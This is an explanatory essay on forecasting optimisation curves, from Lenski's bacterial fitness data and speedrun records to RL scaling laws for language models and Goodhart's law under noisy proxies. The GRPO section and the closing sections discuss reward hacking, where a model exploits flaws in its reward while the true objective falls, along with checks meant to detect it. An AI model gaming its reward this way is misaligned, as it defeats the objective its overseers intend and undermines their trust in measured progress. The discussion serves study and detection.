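Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested the published equations against new measurements in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015). They sampled nine populations at generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They left out the other three because two no longer formed countable colonies and one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the medium, which made the standard assay unsuitable.

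Because the expected gains were only a few per cent, each sample competed against a strain from generation 40,000 rather than the ancestor. The closer match allowed contests to run for three days, which made small differences easier to measure. A genetic marker made one competitor's colonies red and the other's white, so the researchers could count both on the same plate. They ran 1,134 contests in 42 rounds of 27. Eight failed and they discarded 13 extreme results, which left 1,113.

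Because the opponent had changed, the team compared percentage gains instead of fitness levels. This assumes that fitness against one opponent predicts fitness against another. As a check, they rescaled the 2013 predictions for each population and compared them with the new results at generation 60,000. The correlation was 0.82. Four populations exceeded their predictions and five fell short.

| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law | Measured gain | p-value, hyperbola | p-value, power law |
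|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0.006 | 0.54 |
| 50,000–60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| 40,000–60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% | below 0.0001 | 0.035 |

The p-value is the chance of a miss at least this large if the curve's prediction were correct. The test treats the nine populations as nine observations, because repeated contests with one population do not measure how evolution varies from one population to another. Over the full interval, the populations' gains had a standard deviation of 1.42 points, so the standard error of the average is 1.42/√9, or 0.47 points. The hyperbola's prediction missed by eight standard errors and the power law's by two and a half.

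All nine populations had higher estimated fitness at each successive date. If fitness had stopped changing, the chance of nine such sequences would be about one in ten million.

The test is not quite independent of the original fit, which already covered generations 40,000 to 50,000. Only the second row of the table is a forecast beyond that range. The power law passes at the 5% threshold in that row, but the measured gain was about 50% larger than predicted. The p-values are also calculated as if each prediction were exact, although the fitted constants have errors.

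### How much the result rules out

The hyperbola failed because it has to fit both the fast start and the slow finish with one kind of decay. A hyperbola with a ceiling of 2 and a halfway point at generation 20,000 would give a late gain of 5.0%, close to the measured figure. But it would give a fitness of only 1.20 after 5,000 generations, compared with about 1.37 for both fitted curves.

Other curves with ceilings can manage both. Fink and Manhart's version of the power law is a useful comparison. They fitted the gain since the start:

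$$w - 1 = (0.000007\,t)^{0.30}$$

The data again stop at generation 50,000, but this curve implies a gain of 5.2% between generations 40,000 and 60,000. A small change in the formula therefore removes nearly all of the original power law's error. Now take an invented curve that stays within 0.03 of Fink and Manhart's throughout the first 50,000 generations:

$$w = 1 + \frac{2.13}{1 + (256{,}000/t)^{0.4}}$$

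This curve has a ceiling of 3.13 and implies a gain of 4.6%, which is within about one standard error of the measurement. It is not a serious rival explanation, because it has an extra constant and no biological theory behind it. But it does show that the bacteria could still be approaching a much higher ceiling, even though their data ruled out one curve with a ceiling.

Lenski and colleagues are sometimes careful on this point, concluding that adaptation can continue "indefinitely—or at least for a long time". They also note that any model replacing the power law should predict less slowing, because the measured gain was slightly larger in the second interval than in the first. That difference was well within the variation between populations.

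For a curve this flat, having no ceiling also makes little practical difference. If fitness followed the original power law at the experiment's pace, it would take about 2.7 billion years to reach ten times the ancestor's. How far fitness rises over the period of interest matters much more than whether it eventually meets a physical limit.

In *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* (2018), Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito simulated evolution under a power law with no maximum and under four models that have one. They chose each model's constants using the first 10,000 generations of Lenski's experiment. Standard tests of fit rejected none of the five models.

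Data from the next 40,000 generations distinguished the models. The table gives r², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and negative for a forecast worse than always predicting the average of the later data.

| Model | Maximum fitness? | r² on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | No | 0.78 |
| Saturation | Yes | 0.48 |
| Stickbreaking | Yes | −1.6 |
| Thermodynamic | Yes | −1.7 |
| Fisher's geometric model | Yes | −1.8 |

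In the stickbreaking model, each mutation closes a fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling. In the saturation model, the benefit of a given mutation is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so the approach to the ceiling is slower. The saturation model forecast much better than the stickbreaking model, so a model with an even slower approach, which the comparison did not include, might forecast better still. The power law also had one more adjustable constant than three of its rivals, though an extra constant helps less on held-back data than on the data used for fitting.

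A straight line scored 0.82, slightly above the power law. But Passagem-Santos and colleagues fitted it to data from generations 20,000 to 50,000, most of the period they judged it on, so it was not a forecast.

A power law that fits well also doesn't identify the cause of the slowdown. Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, found that the fitness curve alone does little to distinguish between mechanisms, including ones in which mutations don't interact directly. They also used the number of accumulated mutations as evidence. *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment* (2015) derives a power law from the daily feeding schedule, in a model where helpful mutations neither compete nor interact directly.

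### One curve for many populations

In the fitted rate equations, the speed of improvement depends only on fitness, so the least fit population should improve fastest. But the population called Ara+1, which had the lowest fitness at generation 40,000, gained only 2.5% by generation 60,000, less than any other. Lenski and colleagues suggest that its earlier mutations left it with fewer ways to improve. The average curve may forecast average fitness well without describing how fast any one population improves.

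The amount of search per generation also varied. Three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than the ancestor's, and these were the three fittest at every date. If an optimiser improves its own search during a run, the curve can keep rising for a reason unrelated to how far the objective is from its limit.

Whether growth seems to level off can also depend on how it is scored. Fink and Manhart compare two scores, the ratio and the difference between an evolved strain's growth and its ancestor's over a day. Suppose the ancestor doubles six times while an evolved strain doubles nine times. A later, fitter strain uses up the glucose sooner, so the ancestor doubles only five times and the later strain eight. The ratio has risen from 1.5 to 1.6, which looks like progress, but the difference is still three doublings, which looks like a plateau. In the real data,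 both scores kept rising, and the power law fitted both better than the hyperbola did.

### Records in games and machine learning

Erdil and Sevilla had many short series of speedrunning records, rather than one long series like that from Lenski's experiment, so they estimated them together. In their model, each speedrunning category has its own overall pace and its own β, the exponent that sets how quickly improvements shrink, both drawn from distributions that all categories share. The shared distributions help with categories that have few records. When they fitted the model to the first ten records in each of 25 categories and predicted the 1,481 later improvements, the average error was 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for predicting no improvement.

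But the early records suggested a different kind of limit from the longer series. The average β was −1.30 for the first ten records (95% confidence interval −1.51 to −1.08), which is low enough to imply a floor, and −0.93 for the first fifty (−1.01 to −0.86). Ignoring random variation, the early fit puts the floor at about 64% of the first record time, while the longer fit passes that level after about 95 records and keeps falling. An analyst with ten records per game could have concluded with some confidence that there was a floor, but forty more records per game would have removed most of the evidence for it. The early fit still beat the no-improvement forecast, so a model can make useful predictions even if it is wrong about the limit.

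For machine learning, they estimated a β of about −0.5 from 967 improvements on 254 benchmarks. Because this value is well above −1, they concluded that the benchmarks were generally far from their lowest possible error rates.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The series average fewer than four improvements each, and in speedrunning the estimate of β changed by almost 0.4 as the series got longer. The model with exponentially shrinking improvements forecast the held-back results nearly as well, and it always implies a floor because its total improvement is finite. Selection is also a problem, because the data contain only new records and a benchmark that has reached its floor stops producing them. The estimate of β therefore leaves out the period without new records, which is the best evidence of a ceiling.

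The scatter in the size of improvements is another reason not to infer a ceiling from a few small gains. The top of the model's 95% range for the next improvement is about 54 times the bottom, and about one improvement in fifty should still be ten times the recent size.

The benchmark data end in November 2021, so the conclusion describes the benchmarks as they stood then. Later results on the same benchmarks would test it on data not used in the fit. If the floors were close, improvements should have shrunk faster than the fitted exponent implies, or stopped. A benchmark that went on to reach nearly perfect scores would fit the original claim, but it would now have little room left to improve.

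### Reporting more than one forecast

When several forms survive, a forecaster can report all of them in a few steps:

1. Choose the measured objective, the unit of pressure and the forecast horizon before fitting anything.
2. Fit at least one form with no ceiling, one that approaches a ceiling quickly and one that approaches it slowly.
3. Hold back the latest part of the run, forecast it with each form, and drop the forms that miss by much more than the measurement error.
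4. Refit the survivors to all the data, then give each one's forecast at the horizon and its ceiling, if it has one.
5. Work out how much longer the run would have to last before the survivors differ measurably.

*The stagnation paradox* reports that the bacterial populations had reached 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the experiment. The table uses that number as its horizon. Its constants come from the first 50,000 generations, without the refitting in step 4, and it includes the rejected hyperbola for comparison. The invented curve represents a slow approach to a ceiling.

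| Form | Gain, 40,000–60,000 (measured: 5.1%) | Forecast gain, 60,000–73,500 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.70 |
| Original power law | 3.9% | 1.9% | None |
| Invented curve | 4.6% | 2.3% | 3.13 |
| Fink and Manhart's power law | 5.2% | 2.7% | None |

A forecaster could reasonably report a further gain of about 2% to 3% and say that the data do not settle whether there is a ceiling. In the 2015 assays, the standard error for a gain over 10,000 generations was about half a percentage point. Another experiment of that size could reject the hyperbola again, but it could not reliably distinguish a gain of 2.3% from one of 2.7%. Even after 250,000 generations, the invented curve and Fink and Manhart's power law would give fitnesses of about 2.06 and 2.18, a difference of 6%. At 6.7 generations a day, the experiment would get there about a century after it began.

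## Forecasting a reinforcement learning run

Reinforcement learning on a language model repeats a cycle many times in which the model writes answers to a set of prompts, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A large run can take 100,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for one hour is a GPU-hour), so a developer who can predict the second half of a run from the first can abandon a poor set-up before paying for the full run.

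Lenski's laboratory has one long experiment and can only watch it. A developer can stop and start again with different settings, so the forecast has to show which settings lead to a higher ceiling and which only reach the same ceiling sooner. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a formula that separates the two:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

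R is the pass rate, the share of answers that are correct, and C is the compute used so far. R₀ is the pass rate before training and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that point.

### An S-curve that ends as a power law

The formula is called log-sigmoid because it draws an S when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of compute. To see this, write s for the share of the total gain made so far. Then

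$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-B(\ln C - \ln C_{\text{mid}})}}$$

which is the solution of the logistic rate equation with ln C in place of time. Against compute itself, the curve looks different. The remaining gap is

$$A - R = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C/C_{\text{mid}})^B} \approx (A - R_0)\left(\frac{C_{\text{mid}}}{C}\right)^B$$

where the approximation holds once C is well past the midpoint. The gap therefore closes as a power law with exponent B. In the earlier family of rate equations, this late stage has a = 1/B. With B = 1, the whole curve is a hyperbola, the same shape as Thurstone's typing curve, and it flattens from the first unit of compute. Late in a run, halving the gap takes twice the compute if B is 1, and about 1.4 times the compute if B is 1.92, the value Khatri and colleagues found for their standard recipe.

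### Testing the forecasts

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, and an automatic checker graded the answers. Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the problems and had the model answer each of them 16 times every 100 training steps. They fitted the formula to these scores, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate climbs quickly and follows a different pattern.

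They then fitted the early part of a run, extended the curve and let training continue. The forecasts matched the later scores closely for all the stable recipes. But the fitted constants show how little was left to predict:

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Extended to | Share of gain made by then | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard recipe | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90%, then 97% | 0.610 |
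| 8B model, larger batches | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93%, then 98% | 0.645 |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90%, then 98% | 0.710 |

The total gain cannot exceed the ceiling, so the runs gained at most about 0.04, 0.03 and 0.06 over the held-back stretches. When Khatri and colleagues trained the same recipe three times, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 in either direction. In the tests, the runs levelled off roughly where the formula predicted, but the tests are too short to confirm the exact shape of the curve as it nears the ceiling.

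Even so, the choice of formula mattered. For the longest run, Khatri and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, which has the same late behaviour as the log-sigmoid but no slow start. Fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, although the run was levelling off near 0.65. Leaving out everything before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the log-sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The early points distort the power law's ceiling because the curve has no slow start and must bend to fit them. However, the log-sigmoid could never have given 1.0, because the search for its ceiling was restricted to values between 0.45 and 0.80.

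The formula also cannot predict a collapse, because it only rises. Khatri and colleagues' first baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. By then, more than 10% of its answers were being cut off at the length limit. They recommend watching that percentage, since runs at this batch size usually deteriorated once it reached 10% to 15%.

### Raising the ceiling or only the speed

Replacing DAPO, a common formula for turning rewards into weight changes, with either CISPO or GSPO raised the fitted ceiling. Calculating the model's output layer in 32-bit precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same word, and the extra precision narrows the difference. Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised the ceiling.

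Other changes mainly affected speed, including changes to how training averages the loss over answers, rescales rewards and discourages very long answers. Sending each new version of the model straight to the processors that generate answers let training reach about the same ceiling much sooner, largely because fewer processors sat idle.

The division is less firm than it looks. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. The runs differed mostly in speed, and their ceilings were all within about 0.02 of one another, even without 32-bit precision or with the DAPO formula. So a choice that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may make little difference to a strong one, although the extra precision still helped the larger Scout model.

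The early comparisons were also short, typically 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. With ScaleRL's constants, a model has made only about 70% of its eventual gain by 4,000 GPU-hours, so the ceilings estimated from those comparisons depended heavily on extrapolation. The longer runs are better evidence.

A short run can also make the recipe with the lower ceiling look better. With answers of up to about 14,000 tokens, ScaleRL had a ceiling of 0.610 and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours. Allowing 32,000 tokens raised the ceiling to 0.645 but also raised the midpoint to 11,272 GPU-hours. If we assume both start from a pass rate of 0.3, the fitted curves give 0.59 for shorter answers and 0.45 for longer ones at 10,000 GPU-hours. Longer answers overtake shorter ones at about 35,000 GPU-hours.

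All these ceilings apply to problems from the same collection as the training data. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising.

### A law with no ceiling

Other researchers use a simpler formula, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount:

$$R(C) = R_0 + b\,\ln\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. This log-linear law has no ceiling, so a pass rate, which cannot exceed 100%, can follow it only for a time.

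We can compare the two laws using a model with a starting pass rate R₀ = 0.2, a ceiling A = 0.6, B = 1 and C_mid = 1. At the midpoint, the log-sigmoid has a slope of B(A − R₀)/4 = 0.1 against ln C, and its tangent is 0.4 + 0.1 ln C.

| Compute | Log-sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.467 | 0.469 |
| 4 | 0.520 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

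Between half and twice the midpoint compute, the curves differ by less than 0.003. They differ by 0.07 at ten times the midpoint and by 0.26 at a hundred times. The line reaches a pass rate of 1 at about 400 times the midpoint.

### One run followed the line and one bent

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the two laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Each step used 512 prompts with 16 answers per prompt. They fitted both laws to benchmark scores up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

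Up to step 200, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The mixed run began to level off, and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores. The log-sigmoid gave better forecasts for the mixed run's average score and for most of its individual benchmarks.

With only one run of each kind, the difference could come from the training data or from chance. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues had tested their forecasts only on problems like those in training, so this test was harder.

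The fitted ceilings of the mixed run show how uncertain such estimates can be. Cheng and colleagues fitted the same scores twice, first with GPU-hours and then with training steps as the measure of compute:

| Benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling, using GPU-hours | Ceiling, using steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 88.3% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
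| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 31.4% | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 72.1% | 76.2% | 74.0% |

The forecast depends on whether training is measured in steps or GPU-hours, which are not interchangeable because answers grew longer during training and later steps took more GPU-hours. On LiveCodeBench, the estimated remaining gain is 12 points with one unit and about 1 with the other. On AIME 2024, the step-based ceiling is below a score the model had already reached.

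For the mathematics run, two of the five ceilings fitted against GPU-hours were exactly 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. On LiveCodeBench, the estimated midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours. In effect, the fit found no ceiling in those data.

### Why both laws fit

Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the close fits. In their model, the language model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Let u be the probability of choosing a valid strategy. Suppose the model has already learned to carry out the strategies, and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is very small. For a single training prompt, their equation then becomes approximately

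$$\frac{du}{dt} = k\,u^2(1-u)^2$$

where k is a constant. This is the logistic equation with the product u(1 − u) squared. Schaul and colleagues' equation for reinforcement learning has the same form when there is only one task. The learning signal again fades near 0 and 1, and changing the model's internal scores also has little effect on a probability that is already close to either.

With k = 1 and a starting probability of 10%, u reaches 50% after 13.3 units of time, 90% after 26.6 and 99% after 121. As u approaches 1, the remaining gap, 1 − u, falls roughly as 1/t, which matches a log-sigmoid with B = 1. If the penalty is not negligible, the final approach is exponential instead.

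Cheng and colleagues prove that both laws are good local approximations, though neither solves the equation exactly. As u rises from a to b, the best log-sigmoid and the best log-linear curve each have an error of at most a constant times (b − a)², so halving the range cuts the possible error to about a quarter. The log-linear curve fits well because any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough range. A log-sigmoid is also nearly straight over a short range, so it can match just as well.

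The proof makes the strong simplifying assumptions that there is one training prompt, that the valid strategies are equally likely, and that what the model learns from the training prompt helps on the test problems. Cheng and colleagues state that the error bounds stay below 1% for intervals up to 30 percentage points wide, but their appendix gives bounds of 4.9% for the log-sigmoid law and 1.75% for the log-linear law on an interval from 65% to 95%.

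The theorem explains why either law can fit part of a run, but it does not justify trusting a ceiling far beyond the data. Cheng and colleagues note that the fitted ceiling may differ from the level where the reward settles.

### When the ceiling is out of reach

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reached a similar conclusion about short runs. The researchers used chess because they could control the whole training process with little compute. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on examples of reasoning about moves, and finally with reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution.

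Most of Shen and colleagues' runs ended before the scores levelled off. They concluded that such runs are not enough to reliably identify the ceiling of a log-sigmoid, so they fitted only its local slope, which gives the log-linear law.

In the earlier example, the starting pass rate was 0.2, the ceiling was 0.6, and B and the midpoint were both 1. A second curve with the same starting pass rate, a ceiling of 1.0, a B of 0.67 and a midpoint of 5.2 has the same level and slope at a compute of 1. The two curves differ by at most about 0.01 between 0.5 and 2, but at 10 the second gives 0.69 and the first 0.56. A developer with data only from 0.5 to 2 would need very precise measurements to tell a ceiling of 0.6 from a ceiling of 1.0.

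Even without knowing the ceiling, a developer can estimate the returns from reinforcement learning before starting it, at least within the range of compute already tested. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, Shen and colleagues could predict the final puzzle score from the model's loss after pretraining, the first stage, in which it learned from human games. The slope of improvement also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. In a smaller test on mathematics with a language model of 1 billion parameters, more pretraining again led to higher scores and steeper improvement.

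### Training as a damped oscillator

The log-sigmoid's constants come from fitting the curve to a completed stretch of training. In *Predictable GRPO*, Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026) tried to connect the curve's shape to the training settings. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Cheng and colleagues also used, samples a group of G answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and makes the better answers more likely.

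The main assumption is that the expected reward alone is enough to describe the policy. Ghosh and colleagues also assume that this reward has one stable final value. Near the end of training, the pull towards that value is proportional to e, the current reward minus the final value. The constant of proportionality, κ, is called the stiffness.

Two features of training complicate the approach. The first is momentum, which repeats a fraction μ of the previous step. With learning rate η, the change from step k to step k + 1 is

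$$e_{k+1} - e_k = -\eta\kappa\,e_k + \mu\,(e_k - e_{k-1})$$

The second is delay. The answers used for training come from an older copy of the model, which Ghosh and colleagues treat as τ steps out of date. The pull therefore depends on where the reward was τ steps ago, approximately

$$e(t-\tau) \approx e - \tau\,\dot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2\,\ddot e$$

Each dot means a rate of change over time. Together, these steps give the equation for a weight on a spring, moving through a fluid:

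$$m\,\ddot e + d\,\dot e + \kappa\,e = \text{noise}$$

$$m = \frac{1 + \mu + \eta\kappa\tau^2}{2\eta}, \qquad d = \frac{1 - \mu - \eta\kappa\tau}{\eta}$$

Momentum and delay both increase the effective mass m and reduce the damping d. The number of answers per prompt, G, affects only the noise, whose variance is proportional to 1/G. Going from 4 answers to 16 should therefore halve the random fluctuations without changing the average curve.

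When the damping is strong, the mass hardly matters after the first few steps. Dropping the first term leaves a speed proportional to the gap, so

$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)\,e^{-\kappa t/d}$$

where R_∞ is the final reward. This is the exponential approach to a ceiling from the first family of rate equations. Researchers had already fitted such curves to GRPO runs, with a timescale proportional to model size to the power 0.3. At that exponent, a model ten times as large takes about twice as long. Ghosh and colleagues interpret the exponent as a lower stiffness in larger models, but they do not derive its value.

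An exponential and a log-sigmoid can be hard to tell apart late in a run. ScaleRL had made 90% of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours, and its log-sigmoid puts it at 97% by 16,000. An exponential that also reaches 90% at 8,000 GPU-hours would reach 99% by 16,000. The two forecasts differ by only about 0.01 in pass rate.

### When delay makes training unstable

The damping becomes negative, and the oscillator unstable, when

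$$\eta\kappa\tau > 1 - \mu$$

Suppose the momentum μ is 0.9 and the product ηκ is 0.001. With a delay of up to about 27 steps, the reward approaches its final value smoothly. With a delay between about 27 and 100 steps, it overshoots and oscillates before settling. Above 100 steps, the oscillations grow. Without momentum, they would grow only above 1,000 steps.

The exact limit is doubtful because the approximation for the delay assumes that ηκτ is much smaller than 1 − μ, but the two are equal at the limit. In this example, solving the delay equation without the approximation moves the limit from 100 steps to about 148. The condition still correctly predicts that more momentum, a higher learning rate and staler answers all bring instability closer.

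### How well the oscillator fits

Ghosh and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used groups of 4 and 16 answers and ran each combination twice. To capture the slow start, they fitted the version of the oscillator on the border between smooth approach and oscillation:

$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)\,(1 + \omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}$$

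The constant ω determines how quickly the reward rises. The reward rises fastest at time 1/ω, when it has made 26% of its gain, and by 5/ω it has made 96%. The curve explained at least 91% of the variation in training reward for every model and group size. As predicted, larger groups reduced the scatter without changing the average curve much.

These results support the shape of the curve more than the mechanism. The starting reward, the final reward and ω were all fitted to the data, so the fits do not test whether the training settings produce the right curve. They also do not forecast later data from earlier data. A slow start is weak evidence for inertia, because Cheng and colleagues' equation produces one without momentum.

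In the borderline version of the oscillator without delay, the reward should rise fastest at step (1 + μ)/(1 − μ), which is step 19 for a momentum μ of 0.9. If it rises fastest much later than that, a long delay or something else must explain the difference.

### Comparing training reward with held-out reward

Ghosh and colleagues also use the model to check whether progress in training carries over to problems the model has not trained on. Training reward and held-out reward can have different starting points and ceilings, so they convert each to a share of its own total gain:

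$$\frac{R(t) - R_0}{R_\infty - R_0}$$

Suppose the training reward has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 and will end at 0.6, while the held-out reward has risen from 0.2 to 0.35 and will end at 0.5. The training reward has made 75% of its total gain, but the held-out reward has made only 50%. Ghosh and colleagues treat such a lag as a sign of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the reward and the true objective may eventually fall.

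Their second check compares how quickly the training and held-out rewards approach their ceilings. If a reward approaches its ceiling R_∞ exponentially, −ln(R_∞ − R) rises in a straight line whose slope is the rate of approach. They calculate this slope for both rewards over a moving window and divide the held-out slope by the training slope. A ratio near 1 means that both rewards are closing their gaps at about the same rate, while a ratio near 0 means that held-out progress has almost stopped. The ratio becomes unreliable late in training because the training reward is hardly changing.

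With 4 answers per prompt, the two models without special training in reasoning showed a lag on both checks. The smallest model, which was trained on a stronger model's reasoning, had a ratio close to 1 for most of its run with 16 answers.

The evidence for the lag is weak. Both checks need an estimate of the held-out ceiling, but with 4 answers per prompt the curve explained only about 55% to 69% of the variation in held-out reward. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the poor fits to too few measurements.

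The checks can also miss serious problems. A held-out reward that levels off at 0.25 while the training reward reaches 0.90 passes the first check if both make their gains on the same schedule. Since the same program scores both sets of answers, neither check can detect a flaw in the scoring.

Three other measurements help detect different failures. The first is the share of prompts for which every answer gets the same reward, which leaves the model no comparison to learn from. The second is the policy's entropy, or how varied its answers are. If entropy falls sharply, a single number may no longer describe the policy well. The third combines the size of the updates with the mismatch between the current model and the older copy that generated the answers, and can be a sign of instability.

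Ghosh and colleagues have not tested the oscillations or the stability limit on a language model. Their learning rate was low enough that every run should have approached its ceiling smoothly. They reported both effects in a softmax bandit, a small problem of choosing among fixed options in which a single number describes the policy exactly. The language-model runs used one training set with right-or-wrong rewards and adjusted only a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. A direct test would be to measure the stiffness early in a run, then increase the delay, with the other settings fixed, until the reward starts to oscillate.

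## When the proxy rises and the true objective falls

A decay term can slow improvement but cannot reverse it, because it only makes a positive speed smaller. For a curve to peak and then fall, some harm must accompany the gains and outlast them. Suppose the true objective G changes at the speed

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = a\,e^{-pt} - b\,e^{-qt}$$

where the first term is the benefit of further optimisation and the second is the harm. The benefit starts out larger, so a is above b. If the harm fades more slowly than the benefit, the speed turns negative at time

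$$t = \frac{\ln(a/b)}{p-q}$$

With a = 0.1, p = 0.1, b = 0.02 and q = 0.02, the true objective peaks at a gain of 0.53 after 20 steps. By step 100 the gain has fallen to 0.14, and eventually it disappears. If the harm fades faster, with q = 0.2, the objective never falls and its gain approaches a ceiling of 0.9.

### Noise that only shrinks the gains

In the earlier model of a noisy proxy, U = V + X, where U is the proxy score, V is the true value and X is random error. We measure all three from their averages and assume for now that the error is independent of the true value.

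If V and X are normally distributed with variances σ² and τ², the average true value of answers with a proxy score of u is

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,u$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it also holds approximately for other errors if they are always small. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the average true value always rises with the proxy score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of shortfall unavoidable, since any inexact measure produces some of it.

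In the earlier example, the true values and the errors both had a standard deviation of 10 points. If a developer keeps the best of n answers according to the proxy, the average results are:

| Draws | Proxy score | True value | True value if the proxy were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | 45.8 | 22.9 | 32.4 |
| 10,000 | 54.5 | 27.2 | 38.5 |

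Because of the noise, the developer loses 29% of the possible gain at every n. Each tenfold increase in draws still adds true value, but less than the one before.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between the proxy and the true objective in the same model. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper calls the law weak if optimising the proxy becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful. With normal errors, the correlation among the top-scoring answers falls very slowly towards zero as the selection narrows. In the example, it is 0.71 among all answers, 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.19 among the top millionth.

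Selection can still be working when the correlation falls. The average true value is 18.8 points among the top 1% and 35.0 among the top millionth. The correlation drops mainly because the top answers have very similar proxy scores, so differences in score account for little of the variation in true value.

### Errors with heavier tails

If the true values are normal, one formula covers every kind of independent error. Let f(u) be the density of proxy scores, φ the density of true values and h the density of errors. Then

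$$f(u) = \int \varphi(u-x)\,h(x)\,dx$$

Differentiating the normal density φ brings down a factor of −(u − x)/σ², which is −V/σ². The derivative of f is therefore −f(u) times the average true value, divided by σ², and so

$$E[V \mid U=u] = -\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{du}\ln f(u)$$

The average true value depends on how steeply the logarithm of the density of proxy scores falls. With normal errors, the slope keeps getting steeper as the proxy score rises, so the average true value keeps rising too. With errors that have an exponential tail, the slope settles at a constant and the average true value levels off. With a power-law tail, the slope approaches zero and the average true value returns to its level before selection.

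The next table compares three error distributions that all have a standard deviation of 10 points. The power-law density falls as the fourth power of the error.

| Proxy score | True value, normal error | True value, exponential error | True value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 12.4 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 13.4 | 15.1 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 14.1 | 4.2 |

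The three columns are close up to a score of 30. Answers that score 100 are worth more than those with lower scores if errors are normal, but hardly more than the average answer if errors follow a power law. With power-law errors, an answer that scores 100 is far more likely to be an ordinary answer with an enormous error than an outstanding one, because enormous errors are less rare than outstanding quality.

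El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a similar plateau when the true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Once the required proxy score is above 1, raising it further does not change the average true value. With an average error of 0.2, the average true value levels off at 0.81, below the maximum of 1.

For power-law errors, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of candidates than

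$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}$$

where ρ is the overall correlation between the proxy and the true objective. If the correlation is 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995. This is a rough guide at best. In the table, the correlation is 0.71, so the rule would forbid any selection at all, yet the true value rises until the proxy score is around 30.

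Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, demanding an ever higher proxy score brings the average true value back to where it started. They also prove that if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the true value grows without limit.

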